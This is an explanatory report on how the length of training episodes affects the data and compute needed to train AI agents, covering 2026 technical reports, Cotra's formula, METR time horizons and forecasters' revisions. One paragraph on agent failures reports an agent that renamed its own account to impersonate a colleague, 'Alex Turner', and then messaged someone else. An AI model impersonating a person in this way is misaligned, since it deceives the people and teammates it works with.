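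If an agent fails a 100-step task after doing the first 80 steps well, starting again means repeating those 80 steps. Eight new attempts take 800 steps, while eight continuations from step 80 take 160. The continuations are also easier to compare, because any difference between their results must come from the last 20 steps or from chance. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) arranges attempts as trees for this reason, with several endings for each shared beginning.

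The developer has to decide where to branch. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) starts from failed attempts, since successful ones already provide a useful signal. A late branching point gives the agent practice in situations it rarely reaches from the beginning, but the agent is also more likely to have already made a mistake it can't undo. The method uses the results of earlier branches to estimate the chance of recovery. *SPROUT* (2026) applies the same idea to software engineering and records the state of the whole environment so the agent can resume from any turn.

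In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), the agent first practises from points near the end of successful attempts, then from progressively earlier points. This can let an agent that would almost never complete the whole task succeed often enough to learn. Practising only from someone else's successes would leave it unprepared for its own mistakes, so a later phase adds situations that it reached itself.

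Restarting keeps the real final reward and reduces the experience needed to learn from it, but the developer must be able to restore the task exactly. Zhang notes that giving a model the earlier text doesn't restore files, web pages or other hidden conditions, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results vary. A developer can copy a software project but can't return a patient or a customer to last month's state, so the method is hardest to use on many of the tasks with the slowest feedback.

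### Splitting attempts and compressing context

A long attempt may contain more text than a model can process at once. Liu and colleagues split KLong's training examples into overlapping pieces that fit. Each piece began with the task instructions and the paper to be reproduced, so the model had that information even when the piece came from hours into the attempt.

After training on these pieces, the agent's PaperBench score rose from 38.63 to 55.92. Its average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. This stage of training also added thousands of new examples generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of splitting from the effects of the new data and the extra time the agent spent on each paper.

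Another approach is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work when the context fills up and continues from the summary. AI Engineer's account of the General Reasoning talk recommends training the summaries by reinforcement learning too, so that the model learns what to keep. In *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026), a model manages its own context and trains on snapshots taken during each attempt. The developers give each snapshot the attempt's final reward and use the same number of snapshots from every attempt so that long attempts don't dominate the training.

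Splitting an attempt into pieces removes a limit on memory, which lets developers train on longer tasks, but it does not make the reward arrive sooner. Twenty pieces that share a final reward still provide only one signal of whether the attempt succeeded, so splitting by itself does little to reduce the effective horizon. It can also make credit assignment harder. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* points out that pieces of the same session have different beginnings, so GRPO has no consistent group of attempts to compare them with. This is one reason the model's developers chose to train a critic.

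## How long training episodes have been since 2024

Developers have used these techniques to train on much longer episodes. In 2022 a typical episode was one answer of a few hundred tokens, while some agents now train on episodes of up to a million tokens. If the data requirement grew in proportion to episode length, developers would have needed thousands of times more compute. Real training runs therefore test the 2020 formula, at least for horizons of hours to days.

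### From single tokens to million-token episodes

The lengths and periods in this table come from Zhang's survey, except for the pretraining row. The last column counts about 0.3 seconds per token, based on Cotra's reading rate of three or four words per second. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so the times are about a third too long, but this hardly matters because the rows differ by orders of magnitude.

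| Kind of training | Period | Tokens per episode | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Throughout | 1 | 0.3 seconds |
| Human feedback | 2022–2023 | About 500 | 2.5 minutes |
| Reasoning, easy problems | 2023–2025 | About 500 | 2.5 minutes |
| Reasoning, hard problems | 2023–2025 | 10,000 to 30,000 or more | 50 minutes to 2.5 hours |
| Agents | 2024 onwards | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 8 hours to 3.5 days |

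Pretraining doesn't strictly have episodes, so its row shows the gap between pieces of feedback. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, or about two subjective hours. The coding agents that averaged 131,000 tokens per task spent about 11 subjective hours on each. Both averages come from benchmark problems, and training episodes may have been shorter or longer.

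Subjective time counts only the text a model processes. If an agent waits an hour for an experiment and then reads a one-line result, only a few seconds of subjective time have passed. The table therefore understates how long the developer waits for feedback on this kind of work.

### What the 2026 technical reports contain

Agents usually train in sandboxes, which are isolated temporary computers where they can install software, edit files and run tests. Each sandbox starts from an image, a template with an operating system and some software already installed.

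*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes training on more than 10,000 software environments as well as terminal and search tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) both describe reinforcement learning on sequences of up to a million tokens. The Kimi K3 figure comes from 许 (2026), *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, an article about the model's technical report. Liu and colleagues built a system for KLong that can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

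| Model | Longest training text or attempt | Scale of agent training |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 202,752 tokens | More than 10,000 software environments |
| KLong | 6 hours of real time | Thousands of research papers to reproduce |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1 million tokens | Hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once |
| Kimi K3 | 1 million tokens | 51.2 million sandboxes in total |

The second column gives maximum lengths, and typical episodes are probably much shorter. *LongStraw* (July 2026) reports that reinforcement learning often stays at 256,000 tokens or below, about 21 subjective hours, so models have to generalize to the longer texts they encounter in use. It presents a system for training on very long texts, built in response to this gap.

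During training, GLM-5 made 32 attempts at each reasoning problem. The batch size was also 32, which apparently means 32 problems and 1,024 attempts per update. The developers chose problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. Each attempt received a single grade of right or wrong.

Kimi K3's 51,219,741 sandboxes came from 1,505,678 images, or about 34 sandboxes per image. If each image belonged to one task, that would be close to GLM-5's number of attempts per task. The comparison is rough, because several tasks can share an image and the sandbox total includes evaluation. The total also covers several models. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot first trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model.

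The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning is harder to find. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that the developers of Qwen were spending about 5% of their pretraining compute on post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. They thought Google had spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch and more on Gemini 3. They gave no percentage for OpenAI, but it had probably relied more heavily on post-training, since they reported that it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

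### Testing the 2020 formula

Suppose a model uses 10¹¹ parameters to process each token. This is close to Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters but sends each token through only some of them, about 104 billion. Cotra's formula gives

1,700 × (10¹¹)^0.8 ≈ 1.07 × 10¹² data points.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6 more. Together that is 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If every data point is an agent episode of 131,000 tokens, training requires

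1.07 × 10¹² × 131,000 × 8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Real budgets are far smaller. In December 2026, Anthropic published its pretraining results over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Kaplan's figure as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that many used "considerably less" and adds that the company later confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning.

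The compute required by the formula is therefore at least 1,100 times what most of these models used. The table shows the same calculation for other episode lengths.

| Tokens per data point | Compute by the formula | Multiple of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 |
| 23,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 200 |
| 131,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 8,600 |

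Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so 10¹¹ parameters is an assumption. A larger model would make the mismatch worse. In the comments on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token, which would raise the formula's estimate to 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For the formula to give 10²⁶ FLOP with 131,000-token data points, a model could have only about 2 billion parameters.

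The other assumptions don't account for the gap either. Leaving out the compute used for learning reduces the estimate only to 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The calculation also omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, and including it would raise the estimate, especially for long episodes. Nesov points out that a statement about "most" models doesn't rule out the largest, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If one of them used ten times that amount, the formula would still require 110 times as much compute as that model used.

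If 10²⁶ FLOP must cover 1.07 × 10¹² data points, each data point can average at most about 120 tokens, or 35 subjective seconds. That is close to the middle of Cotra's short range, although these models trained on some tasks that last hours.

### Why so few long episodes are enough

The mismatch could mean either that developers used far fewer long episodes than the formula requires, or that each long episode counted as many data points because its effective horizon was much shorter than its length.

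Kimi K3's sandbox count favours the first explanation. The formula requires about 1.1 × 10¹² data points for a model with 104 billion active parameters. Even if each of K3's 51.2 million sandboxes held a separate training episode, there would be only one episode for every 22,000 data points required. The count excludes mathematics problems and other tasks that need no sandbox, but it would take more than 20,000 of these per sandbox to make up the difference.

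The second explanation would be enough on its own only if each episode provided about 22,000 data points. In an episode of 131,000 tokens, that is one every six tokens, or every two subjective seconds. Reinforcement learning with a reward at the end gives feedback far less often. Even a judge that scored every turn would provide only dozens of scores per episode.

The sandbox count is also consistent with a modest compute budget. At 131,000 tokens each, 51.2 million episodes would take about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at a million tokens each, they would take only 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

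Cotra's formula can accommodate these numbers if H is the average length over all the data, as in her robot example. Suppose a model pretrains on 10¹³ tokens and then completes 51.2 million episodes of 131,000 tokens. The average data point is

(10¹³ × 1 + 5.12 × 10⁷ × 131,000) / (10¹³ + 5.12 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.7 tokens,

or half a subjective second. The long episodes contain 40% of the tokens but make up only one in 200,000 of the data points.

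This is roughly the split between pretraining and long-horizon training that Rohin Shah expected. The evidence goes against a different use of the formula, in which a model needs its full quota of data points at the length of the tasks it will perform. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. A quota of 1.07 × 10¹² data points would have required about 43 million attempts at each task. GLM-5's developers found that 32 attempts per problem were enough for a useful update, though they may have returned to the same problems later.

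Shorter effective horizons probably helped too. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten specialist teachers, and K3 from nine. Distillation gave the final models feedback on every token instead of once per episode. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary gave more stable gradients than comparing them only for the token the student wrote. GLM-5's final distillation stage needed only one attempt per problem because the teacher's probabilities replaced the comparison with other attempts.

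The teachers still had to learn by reinforcement learning, and the sandbox count includes their episodes, so distillation doesn't explain how they learned from so few attempts.

More long-horizon data might have made all these models better at long tasks. A budget shows how much data developers used, not how much a model needs to perform well, which is what the formula is supposed to predict. *Kimi K3* reports performance near the frontier on long coding and agent tasks, so the amount used was evidently enough for useful skill. It is unclear whether that amount would also be enough for projects lasting months, because even a million-token episode falls within Cotra's medium range.

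### The cost of building environments

A developer also needs tasks to train on. Pretraining could use existing text, but someone has to build most reinforcement learning tasks and a way to score them.

Developers buy working copies of real websites to train agents that use websites. Kourabi and Patel put the price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI bought hundreds, which implies a total of several million dollars. Developers can reuse the copies for later models. More complicated environments combine several programs so that, for example, a simulated colleague can message the agent halfway through a task to ask for a change.

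Coding environments can come from the change history of existing software. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code. It kept those with a clear description and usable tests, and had a language model work out how to install each program. It then checked that at least one test failed before the change and that all the failing tests passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes. Another method makes new tasks by inserting faults into working programs.

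These methods work better for short repairs than for long projects, because a project's history rarely includes tests for every reasonable way of doing the work. A longer task also gives an agent more chances to try something the environment's builder didn't anticipate.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the compute for training on one hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 long attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Greenblatt thought it reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the environment. A company that spent $1 billion on environments could buy 10 million at $100 each, the price of roughly an hour of an engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

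Greenblatt's prices per attempt look about right for episodes of this length. One episode of 131,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP for the assumed model. Cotra estimated that this much compute cost about a dollar in 2020, and it should cost less now. At Greenblatt's prices, the 1.07 × 10¹² episodes that the formula requires would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

A reader of the Redwood Research post thought Greenblatt's estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, expecting about 100 updates with about 100 attempts in each. Those 10,000 attempts would raise the cost to between $1,000 and $10,000 if they were all at the same task, but developers usually spread the attempts in an update over many tasks. GLM-5's 32 attempts per problem would cost $3 to $32 at Greenblatt's prices, and a developer could return to the problem 30 times before reaching the top of the original range. The 2026 figures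 therefore support Greenblatt's estimate better than the objection, although Kourabi and Patel note that harder tasks need more attempts.

Another reader asked whether training an agent to do a month's work would require a prohibitively expensive month-long environment. The compute might be affordable. A month of continuous subjective time is about 8.6 million tokens, which would cost about $70 for the assumed model at 2020 prices, ignoring attention, so 32 attempts would cost about $2,200. Building a simulated workplace that responds realistically for a month is likely to be much harder than paying for the compute, and the simulation might still leave out whatever makes the real job difficult.

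### Waiting, idle hardware and stale data

Long episodes take up calendar time as well. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and needs 1,000 updates in a row, each of which waits for a new set of episodes. The time spent on generation alone would be:

| Tokens per episode | Time per episode | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 8 minutes | 5 days |
| 131,000 | 44 minutes | 1 month |
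| 1,000,000 | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |

Running more episodes in parallel improves each update but doesn't shorten the wait for it. Using tools and running experiments make the wait longer. Liu and colleagues considered reinforcement learning on complete paper-reproduction tasks infeasible because an attempt can take more than 12 hours. At that length, 1,000 updates in a row would take at least 500 days.

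One slow attempt can delay the next training update and leave most of the hardware idle. Suppose a developer runs eight attempts on equal shares of the hardware, and seven finish in one hour while the eighth takes ten. If the next update has to wait for the last attempt, the eight shares are idle for 63 of their combined 80 hours, or 79% of the time. *GLM-5* describes severe idle time of this kind in simple systems. Its developers avoided it by having some chips generate attempts continuously while others trained the model.

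Continuous generation makes the data stale, since the model keeps changing while a long attempt runs. The early parts of an episode become staler as the episode gets longer. GLM-5's training algorithm compares each token's probability under the old and new versions of the model and limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed too much. This keeps training stable, but the developer has then used compute to generate data that teaches the model less.

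A fixed time limit makes attempts finish together, but it can shift the delay to judging. In KLong's training, most attempts started at the same time and reached the limit together, so the judge received them all at once. The machines that generated attempts then sat idle until judging finished. Liu and colleagues solved this by starting the next round during judging and carrying unfinished attempts forward.

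Sandboxes, by contrast, sit idle while the model generates its next instruction. A K3 sandbox could spend up to 98% of its lifetime waiting, which would leave 12 minutes of work in ten hours. Moonshot's system pauses waiting sandboxes, releases their memory and processors, and can restore one in as little as 49 milliseconds.

Interruptions can also distort what the model learns. DeepSeek's training jobs share hardware with more urgent work, which can interrupt them. If there were a 2% chance of an interruption in every 10,000 tokens, a 20,000-token attempt would finish uninterrupted 96% of the time, but a million-token attempt only 13%. If the developer restarted interrupted attempts from scratch, short ones would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write shorter answers. DeepSeek's system instead saves every token as the model writes it and resumes interrupted attempts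 where they stopped.

Cotra's formula for training compute includes none of these requirements, although she discussed calendar time separately. Developers have kept them manageable at horizons of hours because they can pause, copy and speed up most of the environment.

### What laboratories don't disclose

Even developers who release their models keep important details private. Moonshot published K3's parameters and a 47-page report, but did not release its full training data, reward models or training system. According to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, the company also withheld the number and type of chips used for the main pretraining run, the total training tokens and the GPU-hours. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of K3's compute went to reinforcement learning.

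An upper limit on total compute is public for most of the year's Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic published how their pretraining losses fell over time, but as Kaplan notes, those losses don't depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish more, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three measures, including the allocation of compute.

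To estimate a horizon multiplier from a training run, a researcher would need the number of episodes at each length, how often each episode gave feedback, and how much the model improved. Totals for compute or sandboxes are enough to rule out a trillion long episodes, but not to determine whether doubling episode length doubled the number of tokens the model needed.

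## What measured task length shows about training horizon

Another way to look for a horizon multiplier is to compare growth in training compute with growth in the length of tasks that trained agents can complete in tests. METR's time horizon measurements are the main record of growth in task length.

### How METR measures time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of a task by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR counts the task as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable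 times, it uses estimates, mostly from experts.

An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, and the 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). If k is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours.

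Each task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can count as one long task, because each repair can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier work. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be quicker.

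### From two hours to the limits of the test

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then seemed to speed up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. But a separate forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the current growth in time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

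In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra already considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Locating the 50% point of a logistic curve requires tasks on both sides of it. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, so few failures remain that a handful of runs can move the estimate by many hours. The human times for the longest tasks were also more often guesses. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

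*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The article says the earlier version of the plot had a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. Models were weaker on tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

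The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, which would leave the growth rate unchanged. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rate. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

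The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that took two minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. The increase in difficulty from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much smaller than the increase from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

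### From t-AGI to time horizons

A model's measured time horizon can rise without further training, whereas effective horizon length concerns how much data feedback requires during training. *The Horizon Gap* notes that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, the program that runs its tools, memory and retries.

METR's measure is closer to Richard Ngo's idea of a "t-AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, and Ngo adds a length of time, t. In the AI Futures Project's account, a one-month AGI outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working time, about 167 hours, for the same task. METR's standard is lower because an agent only has to complete the task, and METR mostly tests agents on software. METR still chose one month as the milestone for extrapolating its trend, partly because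 Ngo had argued that a one-month AGI would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries.

The AI Futures Project suggests that agents' horizons were so short in 2025 because the agents had practised so few long tasks. It guesses that their training was perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else, because short tasks are cheap and easy to grade.

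The same account gives a reason to expect the problem to shrink as tasks get longer. People manage long projects by dividing them into stages and replanning when something goes wrong. Once a model has learned to do this, it may need few new skills for a project ten times as long. The AI Futures Project suggests that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks takes more new skills than going from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks. If so, the data a model needs would grow much more slowly than task length once tasks are long enough.

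### Adam Scholl's criticism

Adam Scholl doubts that a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, he points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that this doesn't make Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. He also can't see how to describe Isaac Newton's productivity as a long time horizon. METR's data supports his doubt, since the people METR hired had a time horizon of about an hour by its formal definition. The AI Futures Project thinks this is because they gave up on artificial tasks, not because they couldn't do longer ones.

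One commenter replied to Scholl that METR had found an empirical regularity, which can be useful without a theory to explain it, as scaling laws are. Scholl answered that scaling laws had more evidence behind them.

His other objection bears directly on effective horizon length. METR's tasks have precise specifications and automatic checks, and developers can train models on exactly this kind of task. Software can grade an attempt as soon as it ends, and often partway through, so the effective horizon is probably short for the length of the task. Growth in measured time horizon on these tasks is therefore a poor guide to the training needed for work whose results take months to appear.

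METR accepts part of this criticism. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. But a commenter on Scholl's essay noted that the trend was similar for more and less messy tasks. Horizons may therefore grow at similar rates on both, even if they are much shorter on messier tasks.

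Data on real work suggests how large the difference might be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's measure. The extrapolation puts the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours with 80% success. Naam finds that this is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure, which implies about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Some of the difference comes from comparing different models, and matching them reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. The extrapolation also starts from a general index of capabilities instead of METR's tests, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam responds to.

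### How ability can outrun training length

An agent can complete longer tasks than it trained on if training makes each step more reliable. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, as in the earlier calculation of first successes, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes L steps with probability p^L. Setting this to one half gives

L = ln 0.5 / ln p.

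| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, L is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on a test of single steps. A model could also learn to make fewer errors from short exercises, as some models did in the Sudoku experiments.

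L can also rise without the agent making fewer mistakes, if it gets better at repairing them. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, so L again rises from 69 to 693. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

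In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula and then tested how long models could keep up a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model had all the information and didn't need to plan, the test isolated errors in carrying out the work. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth it had made at least one error in more than half its runs.

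The model's accuracy fell as the run went on, although the formula assumes it doesn't. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers it contained, the more likely a model was to make a mistake at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the record was correct, but wrong answers in it still lowered their accuracy.

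Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for the right result instead of continuing a pattern. Alternatively, the models may have ignored old errors because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

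Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy. With it, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If errors were independent, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy per number would be about 99.95% and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

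### Why errors are not independent

METR's results also conflict with the simple formula. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64. Failure seems to depend heavily on whether a task contains something the agent can't do. Making each step more reliable doesn't help with those tasks, and practice on shorter tasks helps only if it teaches the missing skill.

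Mistakes also persist. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In a separate example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An agent like this might gain more from learning to check its assumptions than from making each step slightly more accurate.

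### Growth in task length and in compute

If data requirements rose in proportion to task length and nothing else changed, training compute would have to grow as fast as measured time horizon. GPT-3 took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, based on its size and training data. Most of 2026's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 320 times GPT-3's compute. If Claude Opus 4.6 was one of those models, compute grew at most 2.7-fold a year between GPT-3's release in mid-2020 and Opus 4.6's in February 2026. METR's long-run trend implies that time horizons grew about 1,600-fold over the same period, or 3.6-fold a year.

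| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Measured time horizon, long-run trend | 2019 to early 2026 | 3.6-fold |
| Measured time horizon, recent estimates | 2025 to early 2026 | 6.5-fold to 10-fold |
| Training compute, GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 2020 to 2026 | Up to 2.7-fold |
| Effective compute, from Astral Codex Ten | Recent years | 10.7-fold |

Over nearly six years, compute therefore grew by about a fifth as much as it would have if it had scaled in proportion to task length. This gap is small, but it would be wider if the newer models have more parameters and so need more data points.

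Algorithmic progress could more than close the gap. Compute grew 10.7-fold a year when better algorithms are included, which would support a tenfold annual increase in horizon but leave little for larger models. So a proportional multiplier is compatible with these growth rates. But better algorithms for predicting text may not be equally good at learning from a reward at the end of a long task.

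Transfer could explain the growth in task length without any multiplier, if long tasks mostly require doing short steps more reliably. Longer training episodes could also explain it, since agents' episodes are now at least 200 times as long as a typical episode in 2022. The AI Futures Project quotes METR's view that training with outcome rewards may have caused the faster growth since 2024, and that this could be a one-time gain. Coding agents average about 11 subjective hours per task on benchmarks, close to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The two units aren't equivalent, but it is far from clear that the best agents can do tasks longer than their training episodes.

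### Why growth rates cannot isolate the multiplier

Long-horizon training can increase much faster than total compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 100. Total compute roughly doubles, from 101 to 200, while compute for long tasks rises a hundredfold. If the data needed for those tasks grew in strict proportion to their length, the agent's horizon could also grow a hundredfold. Reinforcement learning can't keep outpacing total compute this way once it takes up much of the budget, so the forum post *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The exponential growth reported in November is evidence against a slowdown so far, but METR has difficulty measuring long horizons, so a modest slowdown would be hard to detect.

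The uneven scale that Fithian found also distorts the comparison. According to the AI Futures Project, the 80% time horizon rose from one minute for GPT-4 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over most of this range, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for models. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in task length over this period would therefore understate the multiplier.

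Even a perfect match between the two growth rates wouldn't confirm the multiplier. Suppose a model trains only on short tasks, and its error rate per step is proportional to 1/C^a, where C is training compute. By the compounding formula, the length of task it completes half the time is then proportional to C^a. If a is 1, ten times the compute gives tasks ten times as long, the same result as under a proportional horizon multiplier, even though the model never trained on long tasks. If a is 0.5, tasks ten times as long take a hundred times the compute, and a forecaster who attributed this to a horizon multiplier would conclude that data requirements grow with the square of task length.

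## How forecasters have revised their use of horizon length

Nobody has measured the multiplier for language models, so forecasters have had to choose a horizon length (H) by judgement. Since 2020 they have mostly moved towards shorter horizons or replaced H with another length.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first three all made short horizons more plausible.

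The most important change was a lower bar for "transformative". In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI that sped up AI development would soon lead to AI that could do the rest. If people needed ten years to develop an AI scientist, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to one. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and she thought AI development was unusually well suited to short-horizon training.

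The expected need for meta-learning had raised Cotra's 2020 median for effective horizon length to several subjective hours. She still thought that learning new skills efficiently might require long horizons, but no longer thought the first transformative models would need this ability. Developers have enormous amounts of code to train on and could even record engineers' keystrokes. Code also contains most of the reasoning that went into it, unlike a biology paper. Models could therefore speed up AI research by doing tasks similar to those in their training data.

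Cotra's third change was to add the hypothesis that a transformative model would need about as much training compute as a brain-sized language model. She put "significant weight" on it because even her short-horizon range had a median of 32 seconds, compared with about one second for language modelling. At her 2020 central values, this hypothesis lowers the compute estimate from 2 × 10³² to 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers could still use reinforcement learning, but she expected it to take many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. Rohin Shah had made much the same argument in 2020.

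Cotra had changed her mind about what a transformative model must do, not about how much training long-horizon skills require. She wrote that she had seen little evidence that these skills take less training than she had assumed. Some people cited EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from a couple of hours of experience each. Cotra answered that it spent those hours learning things like which way the paddle moves, which a person would see in 15 to 60 seconds, and then searched for good moves. She would have counted as evidence a model that trained on some video games and then learned a new one within a few hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to that, although those games are short.

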